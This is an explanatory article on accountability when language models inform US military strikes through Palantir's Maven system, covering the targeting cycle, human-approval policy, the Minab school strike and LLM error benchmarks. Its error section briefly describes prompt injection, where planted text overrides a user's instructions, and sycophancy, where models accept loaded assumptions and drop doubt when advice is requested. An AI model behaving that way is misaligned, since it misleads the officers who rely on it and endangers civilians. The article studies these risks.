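# Accountability when language models inform military strikes and raids

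## How a strike is planned and what language models do in it

Language models are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions, summarise and draft in ordinary language. Since late 2024 the US military has run them on classified networks, where analysts and planners use them to sort intelligence, question databases and sketch plans. People still choose what to attack and give the order. A decision-support system is software that gathers, analyses or ranks information for a person who then decides. It differs from an autonomous weapon, which can pick a target and fire on it without human input.

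Most of what the public knows about this work dates from 2026. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) relays reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. On the campaign's first day, a US missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 175 people by Iran's count. People have argued ever since over whether AI had any part in the strike.

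Arguments about who answers for such a strike tend to confuse accountability, moral responsibility and legal liability. Accountability is an obligation to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and it depends on what a person knew, could have found out and could have controlled. Legal liability exists only where a rule of law makes a person, company or state punishable or required to pay. An officer can account fully for a decision before a board of inquiry and leave without blame. A state can owe reparation for a raid even if no individual did anything a court would punish. An analyst who skipped a check may deserve blame for a death even if no criminal statute covers it.

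### The targeting cycle

The sequence that leads to a strike is known as the targeting cycle, because the assessment at the end of one round feeds the next. The US manual on the subject, Joint Publication 3-60, divides it into six phases. Van Roo, in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, lists them as the commander's objectives, the development and prioritisation of targets, the analysis of available weapons and forces, the commander's decision, the planning and execution of the mission, and assessment. Shashank Joshi of The Economist has given a plainer version that names the staff who do the work. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) sets it out, as does a shorter version of the same analysis, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. With the damage assessment added at the end, it runs like this:

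1. A commander asks for options. For Iran the commander sits at Central Command, the headquarters that runs US operations in the Middle East.
2. The intelligence directorate, J2 in staff shorthand, uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets. The database also holds no-strike lists, which are registers of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack.
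3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches each target with a suitable munition. Software has helped with this for a long time, estimating the chance of destroying the target, the effects of the blast and the likely harm to civilians.
4. A military lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each possible strike. The decision stays with the commander.
5. The strategy and plans directorate, J5, turns the database into a war plan.
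6. The operations directorate, J3, breaks the plan into air tasking orders, which tell units what to hit up to two days ahead.
7. After the strike, intelligence analysts study new imagery and reports to judge what the weapon did and whether the target needs another attack.

The lawyer applies the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to spare civilians.

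Planning time depends on the kind of target. Planners choose deliberate targets in advance, often by years, and these are usually fixed sites such as bases or bunkers. Dynamic targets, such as a moving missile launcher, appear during operations and may be gone within the hour. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that Central Command keeps a list of deliberate targets in Iran, which the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. They also said that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and less for fixed sites that analysts identified long ago. Any claim that a language model found the targets in Iran has to account for this list, which existed before the model.

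### Vetting and validation

Staff are supposed to make two checks after a proposed target is entered in the database and before anyone gives an order to fire. In vetting, they check that the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current. In validation, they check that the target serves the commander's aim and that the law permits an attack on it. The commander's staff carries out validation with the lawyer's advice. Vetting involves more people, and it is harder to determine who does what.

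The New York Times (2026) gave the clearest public description of that division of work in its March report on the military's preliminary inquiry into Minab. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passes target data to Central Command, where officers are responsible for checking it. When the data is old, intelligence officers should update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides and examines satellite pictures. The two agencies keep dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands to work on targets with the planners. Many officers therefore share the duty to verify any one target, but the newspaper added that they sometimes don't do so in the opening days of a war.

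Human reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. A reviewer who notices something odd would normally send the site for analysis by computer vision, the branch of AI that finds and labels objects in images and video, to compare older and newer satellite pictures for changes. The weakness of this check is that a reviewer has to notice something first, and one with only an old picture has little reason to ask for a new one.

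Validation depends on vetting because a lawyer can only assess a target as the file describes it. The same experts said that planners would have taken the Minab site off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, and there is no reason to doubt this. But a lawyer who reads "naval facility" in a file will give sound advice about a naval facility, even if the site is now a school. Language models now help write these target descriptions.

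### The Maven Smart System

Most of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public description of the system. It draws on official demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and unpublished Palantir documentation.

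The bottom layer of the system is its data feeds. Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. They include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, many in formats that older software could not combine. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that his people once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

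Computer-vision models search satellite pictures and drone feeds for possible targets. When a model detects one, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen, and a human analyst confirms or rejects the label. The system then puts everything on a map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm proposes and ranks the candidates. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) puts the number at "six, eight, ten."

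None of the above needs a language model, and nearly all of it predates Claude's arrival. Van Roo, who worked in the Project Maven ecosystem from 2018 to 2020 and now runs a defence AI company, describes a simplified version of the cycle that the Army used in exercises: identify, locate, filter out unlawful targets, prioritise, assign a weapon, fire. By 2024 Maven could perform four of those six steps. Journalists who write that "AI" did something in Iran often mean these older systems.

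The performance results the military has published for Maven concern speed and staffing. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, using roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Van Roo cites a senior targeting officer who got through 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", which may be true, but an exercise that measures speed and staffing can't establish it. The one widely circulated accuracy figure is discouraging. The Brennan Center reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. That result is two years old and measures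 computer vision, so it isn't evidence of how accurate language models are.

### The language-model layer

Another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects language models made by other companies to the data in Maven. The documentation that CSIS reviewed lists several tools. Maven Threads lets users upload and analyse documents. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions that run on a language model. There is also a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a slow process that Palantir hopes to speed up.

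In tools of this type, an analyst types a question, such as what has changed at a certain port since June. The software finds records that seem relevant, and the model uses them to write a paragraph in reply. The records come from what Palantir calls its ontology, a database that represents each unit, building or sensor report as an object with properties and links to other objects. Van Roo adds two details that bear on accountability. The model can use only the objects someone has given it access to, so a report outside that set can't inform its answer. Functions built with Logic can also write to the ontology as well as read from it, so a model's output can become part of the record the next person consults.

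The description so far comes from Palantir's own materials, while the evidence of how people use the layer is testimony. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses between. He also said the models can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and pick out patterns over time. An unnamed official at the same agency told her that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

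Palantir's demonstrations go further than its documentation, but they are weaker evidence. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action, and pushes one forward in the same window. CSIS points out that the video showed an invented scenario and capabilities that Palantir was still planning. A March 2026 company blog post described Maven receiving detections from an outside firm's AI and from drone sensors, and a language-model agent there answering questions about them and recommending next steps. The post shows that the software can be set up this way, but not that a headquarters at war has done so.

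Analysts have inferred the remaining details. Forecast International published a diagram of Maven's internal structure but called it "somewhat speculative". CSIS said Anthropic's tools might also write some of Maven's code, but noted that neither the government nor its contractors had confirmed this. Neither analysis documents a case in which a plan drafted by a language model went into a real order.

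### What Claude did in the Iran campaign

Claude was the language model inside Maven when the war with Iran began. On what it did there, published accounts disagree.

Several accounts give Claude a modest role. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One, following Joshi, describes it as an add-on, something like a sophisticated interface, that helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and gives no targeting recommendations of its own. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven can suggest targets. Van Roo writes that Claude ran no computer vision, processed no radar imagery and did not pair weapons with targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently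 played no decisive role in choosing targets.

Other accounts describe a much larger role for language models. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the combined system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Brennan Center cites reports that the Pentagon used AI to recommend, locate and prioritise hundreds of targets and to evaluate whether attacking them was legal. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

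The Decoder's number is questionable because CSIS gives almost the same figure for something else, the targets that US forces struck on the first day with the help of Maven as a whole. Readers cannot tell from a count of strikes how many of the targets a language model proposed, and fixed sites of the kind Albergotti describes would have been on Central Command's list long before. Second-hand reporting has made other details unclear too. For example, Forecast International attributes the much-repeated sentence that AI tools were helping to "pick targets" to the Wall Street Journal, while Defense One attributes it to the Washington Post.

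Apart from that figure, much of the disagreement comes from writers describing different things. Klare's claims concern the combined system, and the Brennan Center's concern "AI" in general. Those who play down Claude's role are describing one component. Both sides could be right, since Maven may well have produced ranked lists while Claude fetched, summarised and passed along requests.

The accounts that give Claude a modest role also have weaknesses. Forecast International concedes that how Claude harmonised the other modules is unspecified. The officials who spoke to the New York Times did so anonymously and during an investigation. The phrase "does not directly create targets" could still allow for picking out points of interest, which is an early stage in creating a target. If an analyst asks for the most important radar stations in a province, the model might pass the request to an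 older ranking program and display the result, or it might read the files and rank the stations itself. The analyst would see a list either way. Van Roo thinks that Claude "almost certainly" did not prioritise targets, but he reasons from public information about the system's design and has seen no records of its use. He also guesses that a language model adds most at the filtering step, which protects places like schools and requires someone to weigh rules of engagement and legal opinions against intelligence about civilians.

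There is fair evidence that Claude answered questions, summarized documents and pointed out places and patterns to officers. It is not known whether it also proposed or ranked targets. In late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into Minab, and the role of AI there was unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

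### The pace of the campaign

The speed of the campaign is better established, because officials have publicized it. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. That averages about 340 a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the average. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while the New York Times and other outlets showed the destruction of civilian facilities.

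Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television in October that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports the claim along with Sankar's denial that AI picks the targets. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and he did not separate the contribution of language models from that of the rest of Maven. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is a little over 14 seconds each. That is too little time to check whether the intelligence on a building is still current, so either other people had vetted the targets beforehand or the four hours leave almost no time for vetting.

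The war also spread Maven through the armed forces. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Which models run on Maven now

Claude had no rival on Maven at first because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. That ended after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal appeals court upheld in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

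Replacing Claude took months. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was saying that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" and that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had followed. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports him saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was passing on users' impressions, which don't measure the models' accuracy.

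Sankar declared the change complete on 11 October and said it had not affected operations. He said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The users who build an application choose its model. Two tools on the same platform can now send the same question to different models. Whatever officers learned about how Claude behaves during the Iran campaign may not hold for the models that replaced it.

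## The difference between informing a decision and making it

A language model informs a decision to attack when a person with authority over the attack weighs the model's output alongside other evidence and remains free to reject it. An autonomous weapon can attack without such a person. Maven counts as decision support by this definition as long as a person orders each strike and could refuse. But people can also order strikes by approving whatever appears on the screen without judging it, and the US rules on autonomous weapons barely address this kind of nominal approval.

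### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that can do this counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific and discrete groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but an operator who names a model of tank and lets the weapon look for examples has not selected a target. Despite these definitions, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

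The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a base or ship from a mass attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate. The Brennan Center reads this to mean that broad human input into where and how to use a weapon may be enough, even if nobody approves the individual target.

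Decision-support software can fall outside all of this, because the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that reads reports and drafts a target list may not count as a weapon system, since it has no warhead or trigger. The directive's definition allows a semi-autonomous weapon to point out potential targets to its operator and prioritize selected ones. Oddly, the directive applies if a drone's onboard software does this, but may not apply if software at a headquarters does the same job and staff pass the result to the drone's crew. A lawyer could argue that Maven belongs to a weapon system, since a user can order a strike from the screen that displays the target. The directive doesn't settle the point and leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to a Pentagon dictionary.

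For weapons, the directive requires the armed services to run realistic tests, train and certify operators, complete a legal review, and use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. It requires none of this for software outside its scope, and no senior official has to sign for that software under the directive. The law of armed conflict still binds the people who use it, and the AI principles that the department adopted in 2020 make its personnel responsible for how they use any AI.

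Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill. It would make the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including the development of targets and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change", which suggests he doesn't think the present text covers such systems. He said planners used to ask software how to hit a given target, and now they also ask it which targets to hit. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight but said the challenge will be to loosen the restrictions promptly as the tools improve.

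The directive has other limits. It binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo on AI in January "apparently" removed the directive's central standard, the requirement for human judgment. The removal is uncertain, because in June an advocacy group's letter, ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), still cited the directive as the source of that requirement. The letter also argues that federal law does not clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from killing a person without real human control.

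### When advice becomes the decision

The directive sorts equipment, so it can't show whether a particular officer decided anything on a particular day. For that, one has to ask about the decision:

- Would the person have decided otherwise without the system's output?
- Could the person see the options the system left out?
- Did the person have the time, the information and the authority to refuse?

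An officer who would have decided otherwise without the system's output may still have made the decision. A scout's radio call may be the only reason a commander attacks a bridge, but the commander still decides to attack. A more useful question is whether the officer would also have approved the wrong building if the system had presented it with the same confidence and an equally neat description. If so, the officer's approval added nothing to the output.

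Reviewers need time to refuse a target, and how much they have depends on staffing. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At ten minutes of review per target, that rate would keep about 167 reviewers constantly busy. An army could employ that many, but it would lose much of the staff saving that the military credits to Maven.

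More time does little to help a reviewer who has nothing to check the output against, or who will be penalized for being slow. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within the "cognitive capacities" of their users, and to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". Both requests concern working conditions as much as software, because an officer whose superiors count approvals per shift may formally have the authority to refuse but seldom use it.

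*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) disputes that closer human control is the right aim. It argues that a "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, and that US policy deliberately asks for human judgment instead of constant control. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who remain responsible during a catapult launch even though the Navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and a correction makes a crash more likely.

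Kahn is right that adding a person doesn't by itself make a system safer. But the launch example suits her point because a launch is the same narrow task each time, and engineers can measure how often the computer gets it right. Officers can't use Maven's published results on speed and staffing to decide when not to intervene. Kahn still wants people to use their judgment. She names excessive trust in machines as the main danger and looks to testing, training and doctrine to contain it.

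### Options the commander never sees

A system can also shape a decision before the person responsible starts to think about it. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) gives the fullest account of this. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, describes software that searches the data, discards most of what it finds and shows the commander a single best target to approve or not. By then, other targets, other readings of the evidence and the option of waiting have already been excluded, without anyone deciding to exclude them.

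Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or assuming all is well because it gives no warning, despite having other evidence that the machine is wrong. In the triage trap, the person doesn't have that evidence. In 2003, Patriot missile crews in Iraq trusted the system's automatic threat labels over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Talbert classes this case as automation bias because the crews had the contrary observations but gave them too little weight. An experiment that gives people both the advice and the contrary evidence can measure automation bias but can't detect the triage trap.

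Talbert's own example comes from a training exercise in which an AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and lightly disguised, and the system moved the camera covering that exit down its list and others up. An analyst recognised the role-player's uneven walk only after a different sensor had suggested that the person was gone and the analyst had rewound the footage by hand. The system hadn't malfunctioned. Talbert offers this single anecdote about computer vision as an illustration, not as proof.

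The omission would be harder to notice with a language model. A reader can still find a camera feed at the bottom of a list. But if a model leaves a report out of a four-paragraph summary, nothing in the summary shows that it's missing, so a reader who hasn't seen the report has no reason to ask about it.

Military staffs have always filtered the options that commanders see. Central Command's database holds thousands of possible targets, and no commander looks at them all, so an officer who receives three options from a human staff doesn't see the rest either. I think this shows that filtering is normal, but not that models and staffs filter in the same way.

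A commander can ask a staff what it left out and why, and planners from different specialisms tend to argue with one another. Clark similarly argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a group of planners has built-in checks, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its choice. An officer can also ask a language model for alternatives, but has to think to do so.

The international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey describe a broader version of the problem. They argue that software filters and frames information until operators approve its outputs instead of questioning the underlying intelligence, and that a fluent conversational interface hides how many models and databases contributed to the answer. They treat automation bias as part of this problem. Talbert's separation of the two is more useful in practice because they need different remedies. Training officers to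 be sceptical does not help them consider an option they were never shown.

To address that problem, Talbert wants doctrine to state when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. His other proposals are meant to protect human judgment later in the process. Where staffing allows, the person who finds a target should not authorise the strike. Analysts should record a view before they see the system's confidence score, and whoever authorises a strike should first state the reason in one sentence. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert concedes that some of these measures are impractical when a missile is seconds away, and that people under pressure will find ways round them. He reports no trials of them.

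### Three cases

A model informs a judgment without making it when, for example, an analyst reads its half-page summary of the week's reports on a port. The analyst also has the reports themselves, a recent satellite photograph and a colleague who knows the port well. If the summary is wrong, one of these sources will probably contradict it, and the analyst has time to check.

If the same software summarizes 400 reports that no one has time to open, the analyst can no longer see what the summary left out. This is close to the use that officials describe. In The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*, a source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude says it helps personnel understand a large volume of intelligence reports faster than a human could. That saves time only if people don't read all the reports themselves. Whether a summary informs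 a decision or makes it therefore depends on the workload and on what else the reader consults.

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known example of nominal approval. It is a classifier, not a language model, and it sorts people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the military approved its wide use after finding a sample 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were on it by mistake.

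One source recalled spending 20 seconds on each name, checking dozens a day and adding only a "stamp of approval". On that account, the approval fails every test. Twenty seconds is too short to gather independent evidence, so the reviewer would usually have approved a wrong name. Talbert, who calls the reporting politically contested, adds that reviewers were offered alternatives to a strike only nominally or not at all. The officers also described pressure to produce more targets, which makes it harder to refuse.

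The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. It denies using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and points to directives that require analysts to examine each target independently. Those directives may well exist, but they only set out what analysts should do, so the officers' account of what they did could also be true.

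A companion system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and equipment as targets, and a human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021 and that Israeli forces attacked half of them. So a recommendation did not automatically lead to a strike, though the other half may have been left alone because of a shortage of aircraft rather than because anyone had doubts. In its review of that war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the system had data on targets but lacked data on what was not a target, because nobody had kept the intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected.

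The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 is much harder to assess. Woodcock and Dorsey relay reports that Claude ran inside Maven for the operation, but neither they nor the Brennan Center describes what it contributed. The raid targeted one named man, so Claude can hardly have picked the target. Planners still had to settle where he would be, when to go in and which defences to disable. If Claude condensed old reports on his movements for people who also read the originals, it informed them. If it ranked the possible times and the planners saw only the top one, it did much more than inform them. "The military used Claude" would be true in both cases. Planners preparing a single raid presumably had longer to think than those preparing 1,000 strikes for one day, so they were less likely to approve Claude's output without scrutiny, but that is an inference from the type of operation.

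### What Congress heard in September

Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission considered whether human approval is adequate at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none representing the Pentagon. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

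The military's side replies that people select every target. The unnamed source in The Independent put this most clearly, saying that Claude does not decide what to strike and that this is a human job. Palantir's Shyam Sankar has also denied that AI picks the targets. The Pentagon's AI chief told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the Maven team builds tools that "amplify human judgment" (Stanley, 2026).

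If all of this is accurate, Maven is not an autonomous weapon. That doesn't address the witnesses' argument, because they were not claiming that the software fires by itself. An officer has selected a target whether they compared six sites and chose one or clicked "approve" on the only site displayed.

The evidence about Grok, xAI's language model, is ambiguous in the same way. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer made in June for a lawsuit against xAI. The officer said that a government version of Grok contributed to workflows in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. Claude was therefore not the only language model the military used in the campaign. Woodcock and Dorsey describe what appear to be the same 2,000 targets as "generated by Grok". The declaration,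 as quoted, doesn't support that, because a model could have contributed to the workflows by proposing every target or just by reformatting a munitions table.

A bill that three House members introduced in July would subject any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", nominal approval might be enough. The bill would also impose a stricter requirement that commanders verify AI-generated targets using a source that isn't AI. A reviewer could then check the output against that source, provided it is current. An old database entry would meet the requirement too, but it could confirm a target that no longer exists.

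## The errors language models make in intelligence and planning work

A language model can give a wrong answer about a building even when every report on it is right, and it can also faithfully summarise a report that is wrong. Errors can enter when the user words the question, the software fetches the records, the model condenses the reports, or the model writes its answer.

### Seven kinds of error

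Take an invented case. An analyst asks about a warehouse beside a harbour, and the software finds a dozen reports that mention it.

A language model writes by picking words that are likely to follow the ones before, and nothing in this process requires a sentence to have a source. The model may write that a drone filmed rocket launchers outside a warehouse on 3 May when no drone flew that day. This kind of error is called fabrication or hallucination. Most systems also choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Given the same dozen reports, a model may identify the warehouse as a probable militia depot on Monday and a probable commercial store on Tuesday.

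When a language model summarizes intelligence reports, it can also omit facts or drop a source's doubts. For example, one report might mention a clinic on the ground floor of a building, and a four-sentence summary might leave it out. Another report might say that an informant heard from a cousin that a militia might keep fuel in the building, and the summary might state that the militia keeps fuel there.

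A language model can make errors because the records it receives are outdated or incomplete. If a militia leased a warehouse in 2019 and left two years later, but the software retrieves only the lease, the model may write that the militia still occupies the building. Old records can also mislead people who aren't using a language model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says the evidence on Minab so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error.

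An opponent can also plant false text where the software will find it, such as a forum post about armed convoys arriving at night. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes a more serious version called prompt injection, in which the planted text contains instructions that override the user's. The software's answer can still look plausible to the officer who approves it.

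The seventh error is accepting an unsupported assumption in the user's question. The question "What weapons does the militia keep in the warehouse?" assumes that there are weapons, and the model may list likely ones even though no report mentions any. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) links it to training on human feedback, since people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their expectations.

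A reader can detect few of these errors from the answer alone. Some fabrications contradict the rest of the text or can't be true, but one like the drone footage of 3 May looks like any other detail. An old record is recognizable only if the answer gives its date. Inconsistency is easy to see, but only if someone asks the same question twice. An analyst who rereads the question may notice that it was loaded, but still won't know whether the assumption was false. The reader would have to open the reports to discover that the answer left out the clinic or the informant's doubt. Even that wouldn't reveal that the convoys were planted, because the forum post does describe them.

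### Errors in work with documents

In October 2026, Scale AI, which also builds planning software for the Pentagon, published *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). It tested twenty models on mission analysis, the first step in military planning, in which a staff reads the orders, intelligence and legal papers and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a checklist of 1,257 requirements that sound briefs should meet or mistakes they should avoid.

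The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Models did worse the more they had to work out for themselves, meeting 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgment that no document contained. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5's brief referred to "willing regional partners", so a planner couldn't tell from it whom to call.

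Fewer than 2 per cent of the failures were incorrect or unsupported statements, but the test was poorly suited to detecting fabrication. Another language model graded the briefs against the checklist without seeing the documents, so an invented detail that no item covered would have passed. Some of the omissions came from a 3,000-word limit, since scores rose when the researchers removed it.

The checklist included mistakes such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The average brief contained about four of these mistakes, about two of them critical. In the section on known facts, models made the listed mistake in 44 per cent of the cases where they could have. These percentages are rough because the human planners who checked the grading often disagreed about this type of item. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unknown whether 62 per cent is better or worse than tired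 headquarters staff would achieve.

Okumura isolated the loss of doubt more cleanly by giving four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistics that showed a correlation but no evidence of causation. The models remained cautious about causation in 92 to 100 per cent of trials when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when it called for practical advice. A follow-up message asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71 per cent of cases.

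The scenarios were about companies adopting AI, and caution about causes differs from caution about an informant. Still, a commander who asks for a recommendation is closer to Okumura's practical user than to the academic one. The follow-up result suggests that the models could express the doubt but that the request for advice suppressed it, so a staff could routinely ask the follow-up question.

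Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. They don't name or date the models, so the figures probably describe older ones. Answering short factual questions is also a different task from summarising documents that the software supplies.

### Trials against human staff

In a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, software has drafted plans much faster than people and sometimes better. Software teams build the planning tools, and military operators work on simulated battle problems, such as which aircraft should strike which targets with which weapons.

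In the second DASH trial, in 2025, the AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The general who described the results said the software's plans weren't all viable. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Defense Department's official account says the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true if the human plans also had faults. The teams had only two weeks to build their tools, and in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

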